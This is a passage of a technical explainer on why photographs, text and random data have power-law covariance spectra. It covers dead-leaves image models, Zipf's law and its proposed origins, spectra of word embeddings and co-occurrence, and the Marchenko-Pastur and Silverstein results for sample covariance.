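On a plane of width $W$, a circle of diameter $s$ covers a given pixel with probability $s^2/W^2$. It then also covers the second pixel with a probability $g(r/s)$, which is zero if the circle is smaller than the distance $r$. Suppose that the diameters follow a power law, $p(s) \propto s^{-(3+\eta)}$, and substitute $s = ru$:

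$$P_2(r) = \int_r^\infty \frac{s^2}{W^2}\,g(r/s)\,p(s)\,ds \;\propto\; r^{-\eta}\int_1^\infty u^{-(1+\eta)}\,g(1/u)\,du.$$

The last integral is a constant, so $P_2 \propto r^{-\eta}$. The denominator $P_1 + P_2$ equals $2P_* - P_2$, where $P_*$ is the probability that a circle covers a given pixel. When $r$ is far larger than the smallest circle, $P_2$ is much smaller than $P_*$, so the denominator is nearly constant. The correlation is then proportional to $r^{-\eta}$ and the power spectrum to $k^{-(2-\eta)}$. To match the woodland photographs, the diameters would have to follow $s^{-3.19}$.

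The local decay exponent approaches this limit slowly. For diameters distributed as $s^{-3.2}$, the limit is 0.20, but the full formula gives 0.27 at ten times the smallest diameter and 0.24 at a hundred times.

Exact scale invariance requires object sizes to follow $p(s) \propto s^{-3}$. Shrinking every object by a factor $\sigma$ makes room for $\sigma^2$ times as many in the same area, and only this distribution stays the same under that change. Lee and colleagues call this the cubic law of sizes and derive it for objects of any shape. The law cannot hold for all sizes, because microscopic objects cover the whole image as the smallest permitted size goes to zero, and one object tends to fill the image as the largest size grows without limit. Gousseau and Roueff show in *The dead leaves model* that a picture with no smallest object cannot be described well as a set of shapes, although the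 joint distribution of brightness at any finite number of points can still converge as the smallest size goes to zero.

These limits on size also affect the measured exponent. Lee and colleagues used the cubic law with radii from an eighth of a pixel to 2,048 pixels, and found that the correlation closely followed a constant plus a term proportional to $r^{-0.14}$. A small positive $\eta$ therefore does not show that the size exponent is above 3, because limits on size can have nearly the same effect.

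### Edges or object sizes?

An older explanation needs no particular distribution of sizes. The power spectrum of a sudden step in brightness, measured along a line that crosses it, falls as $1/k^2$, and photographs are full of such edges. *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images* (Balboa, Tyler and Grzywacz, 2001) defended a version of this view, treating an image as a set of regions of constant brightness produced by objects that hide one another. On log-log axes, the power spectrum of one region is flat for waves much longer than the region and falls with slope $-3$ for waves much shorter. The slope for the whole image is a weighted mean of the slopes for its regions, so values between $-1.5$ and $-3$, with an average near $-2$, are unsurprising for a wide variety of size distributions. When Balboa and colleagues simulated Ruderman's counterexample, opaque objects with exponentially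 distributed sizes, the spectrum was still close to a power law.

The averaging argument explains why the slope is near $-2$ better than it explains why the spectrum is a straight line on a log-log plot. If each region contributes a slope of either 0 or $-3$, an average of $-2$ means that regions larger than the wavelength carry two thirds of the weight. For the slope to stay at $-2$ over 2.5 orders of magnitude, they must carry about two thirds at every wavelength in that range. A power-law distribution of region sizes keeps this fraction constant, but a distribution with one typical size does so only at wavelengths near that size.

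In 2003, Millane, Alzaidi and Hsiao, in *Scaling and Power Spectra of Natural Images*, tried to separate the effects of edges and power-law object sizes by simulation. They filled images with disks, either opaque or additive (overlapping disks summed), and varied the exponent of the size distribution from 0.5 to 3. The power spectrum fell as about $k^{-2.8}$ for every size exponent and both kinds of disk. Exponentially distributed sizes gave a similar slope over a slightly narrower frequency range. When they smoothed the edges of the disks, the spectrum was no longer straight on a log-log plot and fell much faster, with slopes of 4.0 to 4.6. They concluded that edges are necessary for the power law and that power-law sizes only widen the frequency range over which it holds.

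Their design favoured that result because the disks were between 20 and 100 pixels across and the fits used only waves of about 20 pixels or shorter. Nearly every disk was therefore larger than the waves in the fit, and Balboa and colleagues argue that each region then has a slope of $-3$ regardless of its size. The simulation did little to test waves that are longer than some objects and shorter than others.

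According to *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (Zylberberg, Pfau and DeWeese, 2012), however, Hsiao and Millane concluded in 2005 that occlusion was neither necessary nor sufficient for power-law spectra. In their new simulations, partly transparent objects with power-law sizes still produced power-law spectra, and opaque objects with other size distributions could fail to.

Zylberberg and colleagues then solved the transparent case exactly. A circle of transparency $\tau$ replaces the brightness $I$ beneath it with $(1-\tau)b + \tau I$, so $\tau = 0$ is opaque and $\tau = 1$ is invisible. Comparing the correlation before and after one more circle, as in the opaque case, gives

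$$C(r) = \frac{\langle b^2\rangle\,\langle(1-\tau)^2\rangle\,P_2}{P_1\,\langle 1-\tau\rangle + P_2\,\langle 1-\tau^2\rangle}.$$

At large distances, the first term of the denominator dominates and is nearly constant, so the dependence on distance comes from $P_2 \propto r^{-\eta}$. Transparency changes only the constant in front. If every circle has $\tau = 0.75$, the correlations are a quarter as strong as for opaque circles but fall off in the same way. In simulations with a million circles per image and diameters distributed as $s^{-3.2}$, the fitted decay exponents were 0.24, 0.23, 0.22 and 0.21 for transparencies of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The predicted value of 0.20 was within the error of each.

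Their counterexample to the edge explanation is a collage in which every circle is 25 pixels across. Such images have many sharp edges, and the opaque circles hide one another as usual, but no circle can cover two pixels more than 25 pixels apart. The correlation beyond that distance is therefore exactly zero, and the power spectrum has ripples spaced about 10 cycles per image apart, so edges alone do not guarantee a power law.

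Mammograms also have power-law power spectra, typically steeper than those of photographs. This is true even though X-rays pass through breast tissue, so that one structure does not completely hide another. Zylberberg and colleagues simulated images closer to X-rays, in which each circle dims a uniform background by a random factor between 0.5 and 1, and again found a power law when the circles' sizes followed one. They propose that power-law sizes explain the spectra of both photographs and mammograms. For mammograms this is an inference from the spectrum, because they did not measure the sizes of structures in the tissue.

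The derivation above covers only size exponents above 3, which give spectra flatter than $k^{-2}$. Setting a largest object size extends it to steeper spectra, such as those of mammograms, man-made scenes and STL-10. For diameters distributed as $s^{-(3-h)}$, with $h$ between 0 and 1, the same integral gives a correlation that drops from its maximum in proportion to $r^h$, and a spectrum of $k^{-(2+h)}$. As $h$ approaches 1, the slope approaches $-3$, the slope for a single sharp-edged region. In this model, making large objects even more common cannot steepen the spectrum further, because the objects still have sharp edges. A photograph in which one animal or vehicle fills the frame is close to this limit, which is consistent with the $k^{-3}$ spectrum of STL-10.

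### Where would power-law sizes come from?

The collage model explains the power-law spectrum by assuming that object sizes also follow a power law. Direct measurements of object sizes are rough, because nobody has an objective rule for where one object ends. Ruderman divided woodland scenes by hand and counted leaves as parts of their trees. Chen joined neighbouring pixels of similar brightness into regions in nine of the Dutch photographs and counted the regions of each area. The cubic law for diameters is equivalent to an exponent of 2 for areas. Chen's fits gave area exponents of 1.93 to 2.59, or 2.9 to 4.2 for diameters, depending on the image and on how similar the pixels had to be. The fits support a power law of roughly the right steepness, but their exponents vary far too much to predict $\eta$.

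Perspective could produce the cubic law even if all objects had the same physical size. Chen develops a model by Chi in which objects stand at random on flat ground. The visible strip of ground at distance $x$ widens in proportion to $x$, so the number of objects between $x$ and $x + dx$ is proportional to $x\,dx$. An object at distance $x$ has an apparent size $s \propto 1/x$. Changing variables turns $x\,dx$ into $s^{-3}\,ds$, which is the cubic law, provided that objects are sparse enough not to hide most of what lies behind them. Chen compared the model with laser measurements of distance in 25 forest scenes. Beyond 10 metres, the model fitted better than one in which objects fill three-dimensional space, but it had one more adjustable parameter.

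Chen nevertheless doubts that perspective is the main cause. Chen's tests compared neighbouring pixels at the original size and after shrinking the image by factors of 2 and 4. Many of 14 flat texture images, which have no depth, were also nearly scale-invariant. So were horizontal strips of a landscape photograph, each showing things at about the same distance, and the strips were closer to scale-invariant than the whole photograph. Chen suggests that averaging pixels weakens noise but strengthens slopes and boundaries, and that the two effects can cancel. In Chen's simulation of this, the match between scales was close at a factor of 2 but gone by a factor of 4, so the cancellation can hardly account for a power law over 2.5 orders of magnitude.

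Perspective can't explain the power-law spectra of mammograms, because the range of distances is too small to matter. If power-law sizes explain these spectra, the structures in the tissue must themselves have power-law sizes, and the collage model doesn't explain why they would.

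## Why does text have a power-law spectrum?

Text can get a power-law spectrum from its word frequencies, even though words do not lie on a grid and so cannot be shifted or rescaled like an image. In most large texts, the $i$-th most frequent word has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/i$, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. This pattern is called Zipf's law, after the linguist George Zipf, who described it in the 1930s. In the simplest way of turning text into numbers, the covariance eigenvalues nearly equal the word frequencies, so they roughly follow Zipf's law too. The spectra of learned embeddings also depend on which words appear together.

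### One-hot tokens

One-hot coding gives every token in the vocabulary its own feature. A token is then a vector with a 1 in its own position and zeros everywhere else. If token $i$ has frequency $p_i$, feature $i$ equals 1 with probability $p_i$ and has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. Two features can never equal 1 at once, so their covariance is $-p_i p_j$. In matrix form,

$$C = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}.$$

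An eigenvector $a$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ must satisfy $p_i a_i - p_i\,(p\cdot a) = \lambda a_i$. Solving for $a_i$, multiplying by $p_i$ and summing over the vocabulary gives a condition on $\lambda$ alone:

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{p_i - \lambda} = 1.$$

As $\lambda$ rises from one frequency to the next larger one, the left side increases from minus infinity to plus infinity and passes 1 exactly once, so each gap between neighbouring frequencies contains one eigenvalue. The last eigenvalue is zero because the entries of a one-hot vector always sum to 1, so their sum has no variance.

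A vocabulary of four words that follows Zipf's law exactly has frequencies in the ratio $1 : \tfrac12 : \tfrac13 : \tfrac14$:

| Rank | Frequency | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.192 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0 |

The match is loose here because the gaps between consecutive frequencies are wide, but in a real vocabulary they narrow quickly. The $k$-th eigenvalue lies between $p_{k+1}$ and $p_k$, which under Zipf's law differ by only 1% at rank 100. A power law in the frequencies therefore produces a power law in the spectrum with the same exponent.

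### Why an exponent of 1 is a borderline case

Zipf's law corresponds to a spectral exponent of 1, or $\alpha = 0$, where the variance beyond rank $r$ falls only logarithmically. The sum of $1/k$ from rank $r$ to the vocabulary size $V$ is about $\ln(V/r)$, which grows without limit as $V$ grows, whereas for any positive $\alpha$ the total stays finite however many words there are. These are the shares of the total frequency beyond each rank, which are almost the same as the shares of the variance:

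| Beyond rank | Exponent 1, 50,000 words | Exponent 1, 500,000 words | Exponent 2, 50,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 79% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 54% | 62% | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 45% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 14% | 29% | 0.005% |

In the first column, where the exponent is 1, each tenfold increase in rank lowers the remaining share by the same 20 percentage points, whereas with exponent 2 it divides that share by about ten. Vocabulary size also matters at exponent 1, where adding 450,000 rare words doubles the share beyond rank 10,000. The WikiText fits put real text very close to this borderline exponent.

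Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analyzed training in this borderline case. A linear bigram model predicts the next token from the current one using a $V \times V$ table of weights. Each token's row should converge to the frequencies of the tokens that follow it. With one-hot inputs and squared error, gradient descent learns each row independently, at a speed proportional to its token's frequency. At a step size of $1/p_1$, each step multiplies the error in row $k$ by $1 - p_k/p_1$, which is $1 - 1/k$ under Zipf's law. After $t$ steps, the model has learned the rows with $k$ well below $t$ and hardly changed those with $k$ well above $t$.

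The excess loss still remaining is therefore roughly the share of the frequency beyond rank $2t$ (the 2 comes from squaring the error), or $1 - \ln(2t)/\ln V$. Setting this equal to a target fraction $\varepsilon$ of the starting excess gives

$$t \approx \tfrac12 V^{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Doubling the vocabulary size $V$ means it takes about 1.9 times as many steps to bring the excess down to 10%. With any exponent above 1, the number of steps stops depending on $V$ once $V$ is large, and the excess falls as the power law $t^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. Kunstner and Bach point out that earlier theories of scaling assumed an exponent above 1, so they don't cover Zipf's law.

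They also studied sign descent, which moves every weight by the same fixed amount at each step and is a simple stand-in for Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. With sign descent, the model no longer learns rare words more slowly than common ones, but weights that have reached their targets keep jumping back and forth across them. For the largest weights to arrive within $t$ steps, the step size must be proportional to $1/t$. The jumping of the $V$ weights in a row then adds an error proportional to $V/t^2$, so $t$ has to grow as $\sqrt V$. Doubling the vocabulary therefore requires about 1.4 times as many steps. When the exponent is well above 1, the number of steps still grows as $\sqrt V$ for sign descent but doesn't grow for gradient descent, so the better method depends on the data.

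On OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, both methods came close to these predictions with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The derivation assumes that the words following any given word also have power-law frequencies with the same exponent, which was approximately true in this text. The results are for training error with the whole dataset used at every step, so they describe how the loss falls with training time, not with the amount of data.

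### From one-hot vectors to embeddings

Language models replace one-hot vectors with embeddings of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. If token $k$ has the embedding $v_k$, the average of $x x^{\top}$ over a text is

$$\Sigma = \sum_k p_k\, v_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Subtracting the mean moves each eigenvalue no further than its neighbor, as in the one-hot case. When the vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular, $\Sigma v_j = p_j v_j$, so the eigenvalues are again the frequencies. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* relies on this in its proof. The proof assumes that the frequencies follow a power law with an exponent above 1, and that the vectors have unit length and overlap less as the embedding gets wider, as random vectors do. The paper supports these assumptions with general arguments about random vectors and text, but does not measure the overlaps in a trained model.

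When the vocabulary is much larger than the embedding dimension, the token vectors can't all be perpendicular. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, so at most 768 of its token vectors could be. If all the vectors had length 1 and random directions, the thousands of rare words would together add a roughly similar amount of variance in every direction. By a quick calculation from Zipf's law, this background variance would exceed the frequency of any single word beyond about rank 130. The first hundred or so eigenvalues would still follow the word frequencies, but later ones would depend on how many rare vectors happened to point in similar directions. The two WikiText fits had about 4,000 and 8,000 features for 7,216 distinct tokens, and by the same calculation the background would stay below the frequencies at every rank. That may be one reason their exponents were so close to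 1.

Unlike random embeddings, trained embeddings give words with related meanings similar vectors, which shifts variance from some directions to others. Suppose two words have the same frequency $p$ and unit vectors with cosine similarity $\rho$. As with the two pixels at the beginning, the eigenvalues are $p(1+\rho)$ for the direction the words share and $p(1-\rho)$ for the direction that separates them. With $\rho = 0.6$, the first is four times the second, although the words are equally common. Vector lengths also affect the eigenvalues. When the vectors are perpendicular, each eigenvalue is $p_k$ times the squared length of $v_k$, so if training made the vectors of common words longer, the spectrum would be steeper than Zipf's law.

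### Spectra of word co-occurrence

Older embedding methods such as word2vec learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let $P(i,j)$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ in the same short window of text, and define

$$M(i,j) = \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}.$$

This ratio is 1 when the words are unrelated and greater than 1 when they occur together more often than chance would predict. Dividing by $P(i)P(j)$ removes the effect of overall frequency, so Zipf's law cannot directly produce a power law in the spectrum of $M$. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) connects $M$ to embeddings through an earlier result that word2vec learns the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of a matrix close to $\log M$. If every word counts equally, the variance of the word vectors along each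 principal direction is then the corresponding eigenvalue.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, calculated the spectrum of $M$ for an artificial vocabulary. Each word is a list of $d$ yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, and all $2^d$ combinations exist. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently with a strength $s$ between 0 and 1. If half the words have the attribute, its effect on a pair of words is the matrix

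$$\begin{pmatrix} 1+s & 1-s \\ 1-s & 1+s \end{pmatrix},$$

where the diagonal applies to words that agree on the attribute and the off-diagonal to words that differ. Its eigenvalues are 2 and $2s$. Because the attributes act independently, $M$ is a product of such matrices, and each of its eigenvalues is a product of one eigenvalue from every attribute. There is thus one eigenvalue for each possible set of attributes, equal to $2^d$ times the strengths in that set.

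With three attributes of strength 0.5, the eigenvalues fall into separate bands, with one at 8, three at 4, three at 2 and one at 1. Strengths of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 break up the bands and give 8, 7.2, 4, 3.6, 0.8, 0.72, 0.4 and 0.36. When Korchinski and colleagues averaged over simulations with eight attributes, nearly equal strengths produced clear bands, while more varied strengths merged them into a smooth curve that a log-normal distribution fitted well. This is expected because the logarithm of an eigenvalue is a sum of many independent terms, and such sums tend towards a bell curve.

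If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each attribute adds about ½ to the variance of $\ln\lambda$. With eight attributes, the standard deviation is 2, and the slope of the density on log-log axes changes by 0.58 for every factor of ten in $\lambda$. With 32 attributes, the standard deviation is 4, which is large enough for a log-normal to look like a power law over a short range. But 32 attributes allow four billion words, and a real vocabulary would contain a tiny fraction of them. *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, a survey of how the two distributions arise, also finds that they are closely connected.

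The log-normal spectrum holds for $M$ but not for $\log M$. Taking the logarithm turns the product over attributes into a sum, which has at most $d+1$ nonzero eigenvalues. With eight attributes, the vocabulary has 256 words, and $M$ has up to 256 nonzero eigenvalues, but $\log M$ has at most nine. Since word2vec learns something close to $\log M$, its embeddings would not have the log-normal spectrum in this model. Real text has a broad spectrum even after taking the logarithm, so independent yes-or-no attributes cannot be the whole explanation.

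Continuous properties give a power law more directly. Karkada and colleagues found that months, and likewise years in history, co-occur less the further apart they are in time, and that an exponential $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$ describes the decline well. Here $\Delta x$ is the distance in time and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the association fades. The association depends only on the distance and not on the date, which is the same shift symmetry as in photographs. For evenly spaced words on a closed cycle such as the calendar, the eigenvectors are therefore waves, and in the limit of many words the eigenvalues are proportional to

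$$\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2 k^2}, \qquad k = \pi n, \quad n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

For short waves the eigenvalues fall as $1/n^2$, and since each $n$ has one sine and one cosine, the spectral exponent is 2. The exponential's sharp peak at zero distance produces the power-law tail, much as sharp edges do in an image. If the same exponential applied to places on a two-dimensional map, the exponent would be 1.5. These power laws do not come from word frequency. They also cover only a short range, since the twelve months give only twelve eigenvalues. No one has shown that such spectra combine into a single power law across a whole vocabulary.

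Categories form another kind of structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) found that words co-occur more when they are closer together in WordNet, a database that links each noun to a more general one, such as owl to bird and bird to animal. For a symmetric tree, the paper proved that the leading eigenvectors separate broad categories first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. The same order appeared in word2vec embeddings and in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. If every level down the tree doubled the number of splits and divided their eigenvalues by a fixed factor, the spectrum would be a power law with steps. The paper proved the order of the eigenvalues, but not that they shrink by a fixed factor at each level.

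### Why do word frequencies follow Zipf's law?

In 1953, the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot explained Zipf's law as the result of efficient communication. Dodds (2020), in *Mechanisms for Generating Power-Law Size Distributions, Part 4*, gives the argument step by step in lecture notes. Suppose that the shortest strings of letters become words first. With $m$ letters, there are $m$ words of one letter, $m^2$ of two and so on, so the length of the $j$-th word grows as $\log_m j$. Let $c_j$ be the cost of using word $j$, $K = \sum_j p_j c_j$ the average cost, and $H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$ the average information per word. Minimising the cost per unit of information, $K/H$, while the frequencies sum to 1 gives

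$$\ln p_j = -\frac{H}{K}\,c_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_j = (j+1)^{-H/K} \quad\text{if } c_j = \ln(j+1).$$

A logarithmic cost therefore leads to a power-law frequency. For an unlimited vocabulary, the frequencies sum to 1 only if the exponent is about 1.73, which is much too steep. Dodds objects that the exponent depends too much on a loose definition of cost. For example, the calculation above leaves out the space between words because its cost is the same for every word. Counting the space as one more letter in each word, with a 26-letter alphabet, lowers the exponent to about 1.03. The argument can thus explain an exponent near 1, but only with a suitable choice of cost.

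Miller (1957), in *Some Effects of Intermittent Silence*, replaced efficiency with chance. A monkey types at random, hitting each of $A$ letter keys equally often and the space bar with probability $s$, but never the space bar twice in a row. The probability that a word has $\ell$ letters is $s(1-s)^{\ell-1}$. There are $A^\ell$ possible words of that length, all equally likely, so each has a frequency proportional to $[(1-s)/A]^\ell$. Ranking the words from shortest to longest gives a word of length $\ell$ a rank roughly proportional to $A^\ell$. Eliminating $\ell$ leaves

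$$p(r) \propto r^{-d}, \qquad d = 1 - \frac{\ln(1-s)}{\ln A}.$$

With Miller's values for English, 26 letters and $s = 0.18$, the exponent is 1.06. To allow roughly for the many letter strings that aren't English words, Miller reduced the number of letters to three, which raises the exponent to about 1.2. Mandelbrot had found values around 1.2 in real texts.

The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. In both, the number of possible words grows exponentially with length while the frequency of each word falls exponentially, and combining the two exponentials gives a power law. Miller credited Mandelbrot with showing that random spacing is optimal, so that the monkeys encode information as well as their keyboard allows. *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for codes in which every word is different but a string written without spaces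 need not be separable into words.

Random typing nevertheless fits real text poorly in detail. Miller's 26 one-letter words all have the same frequency, and each is 32 times as common as any of the 676 two-letter words, whereas real frequencies fall steadily from the first rank onwards. Making some letters more likely than others smooths out these steps, but Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, still reject the claim that random texts reproduce the real distribution. In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed another rival to Mandelbrot's account, in which writers reuse words in proportion to how often those words have already appeared. Dodds considers models of this kind the best match to observations, though the tests in the notes concern web links and Linux packages, not words.

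Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, look for a cause that could apply outside language as well. They measure how rare a word is by $E = -\ln p$ and show that its rank $r$ satisfies

$$\ln r = E + \ln P_S(E),$$

where $P_S(E)$ is a smoothed version of the distribution of $E$ across the running text. Zipf's law holds exactly when $P_S$ is flat. A randomly chosen word of a text is then equally likely to come from any order of magnitude of frequency, which is why each tenfold step in rank held an equal share of the variance in the table above. $P_S$ does not even have to be very flat. The range of $E$ in real text is so wide that moderate bumps hardly bend the rank plot.

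A wide range can come from a hidden variable that mixes several narrow distributions. Aitchison and colleagues propose that, for words, this variable is the part of speech. There are few conjunctions, each of them common, and many nouns, most of them rare. All the words together followed Zipf's law, but individual parts of speech did not, with the possible exception of verbs. Differences between parts of speech accounted for 58% of the variance in $E$, so something else must account for the rest. Aitchison and colleagues tentatively suggest that parts of speech differ so much in frequency because grammatical words fit into almost any sentence, while most nouns fit into few.

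Random typing is a special case in which the hidden variable is word length. In a simulation with four letters, words of any single length had a very narrow range of frequencies, but words of all lengths together came close to following Zipf's law. This mechanism doesn't explain every case. When Aitchison and colleagues reanalysed antibody sequences from 14 zebrafish, sequence length, the obvious candidate for the hidden variable, explained less than half the variance in 12 of the fish. Even sequences of a single length obeyed Zipf's law.

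### What random typing means for explanations based on covariance

Miller's monkey produces text without grammar or meaning, yet the text's one-hot covariance has a power-law spectrum with an exponent of about 1.06. A power law in the inputs is therefore not evidence that a text has grammar or meaning. The power law depends partly on how the text is divided into features. It appears only when the text is split into words at the spaces. When the same text is coded letter by letter, it has 27 features, and 25 of the eigenvalues are equal.

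Theories that derive learning curves from the covariance are compatible with this, because they concern how quickly a model learns, not what it learns. Kunstner and Bach's assumption about the frequencies of following words holds even when every word is drawn independently, so their formulas also apply to monkey text. Gradient descent would fill in the rows for common words early and those for rare words late, and the excess loss would decline slowly, as it does for English. But every row would end up holding the same overall word frequencies, because the current word gives no information about the next. The loss would then stop falling at the level achieved by guessing from those frequencies alone.

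The co-occurrence matrix does distinguish the two kinds of text. Words in monkey text are independent, so $P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)$, every entry of $M$ is 1, and all but one of its eigenvalues are zero, apart from sampling noise. Monkey text also lacks the correlations between distant words that some explanations of language-model scaling rely on. Zipf's law can account for the spectrum of one-hot tokens, and for the top of an embedding's spectrum when the token vectors barely overlap, but what a language model gains from context depends on statistics other than word frequencies.

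## What spectrum does random data have, and what turns it into a power law?

Independent random numbers of equal variance lack the structure that gives photographs and text their power laws. Their population eigenvalues are all equal, but their sample eigenvalues spread out according to the Marchenko-Pastur law. Making the population eigenvalues unequal is enough to turn the spectrum into a power law, even if the data are still random.

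### Why equal variances give unequal eigenvalues

Take $T$ samples of $N_{\text{in}}$ independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $q = N_{\text{in}}/T$. The diagonal entries of the sample covariance matrix $C$ are close to 1. The off-diagonal entries are zero in the population, but in the sample each is an average of $T$ random products and has variance $1/T$. Each is small when $T$ is large, but the squares of the off-diagonal entries in a row add up to about $N_{\text{in}}/T = q$, which stays the same when $N_{\text{in}}$ and $T$ grow in proportion.

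For any symmetric matrix, the squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries, so

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{in}}}\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = \frac{1}{N_{\text{in}}}\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}^2 \approx 1 + q.$$

The average eigenvalue is about 1, so the variance of the eigenvalues is about $q$. With four samples per feature, their standard deviation is 0.5, and halving it takes four times as many samples.

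### Deriving the Marchenko-Pastur law

The full shape of the spread comes from the resolvent $G(z) = (z - C)^{-1}$, where $z$ is a complex number that stands for $z$ times the identity matrix. Its average diagonal entry is

$$g(z) = \frac{1}{N_{\text{in}}}\,\mathrm{tr}\,G(z) = \frac{1}{N_{\text{in}}}\sum_i \frac{1}{z-\lambda_i}.$$

If $z = x - i\epsilon$ with a small positive $\epsilon$, the imaginary part of each term is a narrow peak at $x = \lambda_i$ with area $\pi$. Dividing the imaginary part of $g$ by $\pi$ therefore gives a slightly blurred histogram of the eigenvalues, which becomes their density $\rho(x)$ as the matrix grows and $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero.

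Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, finds $g$ by leaving out one sample at a time. Let $x_t$ be the vector of features in sample $t$, so that $C = \frac1T\sum_t x_t x_t^{\top}$. Taking the trace of $(z - C)\,G = 1$ gives

$$z N_{\text{in}}\, g - \frac1T\sum_t x_t^{\top} G\, x_t = N_{\text{in}}.$$

The terms in the sum are awkward because $G$ depends on $x_t$. Let $G_{(t)}$ be the resolvent without sample $t$, and let $h = \frac1T x_t^{\top} G_{(t)} x_t$. A standard formula for adding one sample back to the matrix then gives

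$$\frac1T x_t^{\top} G\, x_t = \frac{h}{1-h}.$$

Now $x_t$ is independent of $G_{(t)}$. Products of different features average out and squares average to 1, which leaves $h \approx \frac1T \mathrm{tr}\,G_{(t)} \approx q g$. Putting this into the trace equation and dividing by $N_{\text{in}}$ gives an equation in $g$ alone:

$$z g - \frac{g}{1 - q g} = 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q z\, g^2 - (z - 1 + q)\, g + 1 = 0.$$

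The quadratic formula has $(z-1+q)^2 - 4qz$ under the square root, and this equals $(z - \lambda_+)(z-\lambda_-)$ with $\lambda_\pm = (1\pm\sqrt q)^2$. Between these two values the root is imaginary, so the density there is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - x)(x - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi q\, x}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = (1 \pm \sqrt q)^2,$$

and outside them it is zero. When $q > 1$, a further fraction $1 - 1/q$ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. If the features have variance $\sigma^2$ instead of 1, every eigenvalue is multiplied by $\sigma^2$.

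At $q = 0.25$ the eigenvalues run from 0.25 to 2.25, a factor of nine. Random data with the dimensions of CIFAR-10 (50,000 samples of 3,072 features) have $q = 0.06$ and eigenvalues between about 0.57 and 1.56. A power law with exponent 1.35 over the same 3,072 ranks would fall by a factor of about 50,000.

The contrast is less obvious when the numbers of features and samples are nearly equal. At $q = 0.99$ the lower edge is 0.000025 and the upper edge is 3.98, so the eigenvalues of structureless data cover five orders of magnitude. At $q = 1$ the density simplifies to

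$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{4-x}{x}} \approx \frac{1}{\pi}\,x^{-1/2} \quad\text{for small } x.$$

On log-log axes this is a straight line with slope $-\tfrac12$, and at $q = 0.99$ it is nearly straight over about four orders of magnitude. The line is purely a sampling effect. Doubling the number of samples raises the lower edge to about 0.09 and removes most of the line.

The slope also distinguishes this spectrum from the power laws in natural data. A ranked power law has a density exponent of $1 + 1/(1+\alpha)$, which is always above 1. Here the exponent is only ½, so most eigenvalues are large and just 6% are below 0.01. A rank plot stays fairly flat and then drops steeply at the end.

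### How sampling distorts a true power law

Most data have unequal population eigenvalues. Write $\tau_j$ for the $j$-th of them. The leave-one-out argument still works, except that directions with more variance now count for more in $h$. The result is usually known as the Silverstein equation, after the mathematician Jack Silverstein, who proved it under very general conditions in 1995:

$$g = \frac{1}{N_{\text{in}}}\sum_{j} \frac{1}{z - \tau_j w}, \qquad\text{where}\quad w = 1 - q\,(1 - z g).$$

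If every $\tau_j$ equals 1, this equation reduces to the quadratic above. For a power-law population, it must be solved numerically. The theoretical densities for CIFAR-10 and WikiText come from this equation.

Finite sampling hardly affects the top of a power-law spectrum. With an exponent of 1.5, the eigenvalue at rank $r$ changes by a fraction of roughly $r/T$ on average, or about 1% at rank 100 with 10,000 samples. The bottom changes much more. Solving the equation for an exponent of 1.5 gives the smallest nonzero sample eigenvalue, here divided by the value of the exact power law at the same rank:

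| Features per sample, $q$ | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue relative to the power law |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.25 |

Chance correlations push the smallest eigenvalues down, most strongly near $q = 1$. But when features far outnumber samples, the directions that the samples span also pick up variance from the directions they miss, which pushes the smallest eigenvalues up. The tail of a rank plot can therefore bend either way even if the population follows a perfect power law. At $q = 0.06$ the error is only 20%, which is too small to explain the steep tail of raw CIFAR-10.

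Power-law data also have the slope of $-\tfrac12$ near $q = 1$. *Does Natural Data Really Have a Power-Law Spectrum?* simulated such data with exponent 1.7 and $q = 0.99$ and found this slope among the small eigenvalues. The density of the large eigenvalues fell with the expected exponent of about 1.59.

### Gaussian data with the spectrum of photographs

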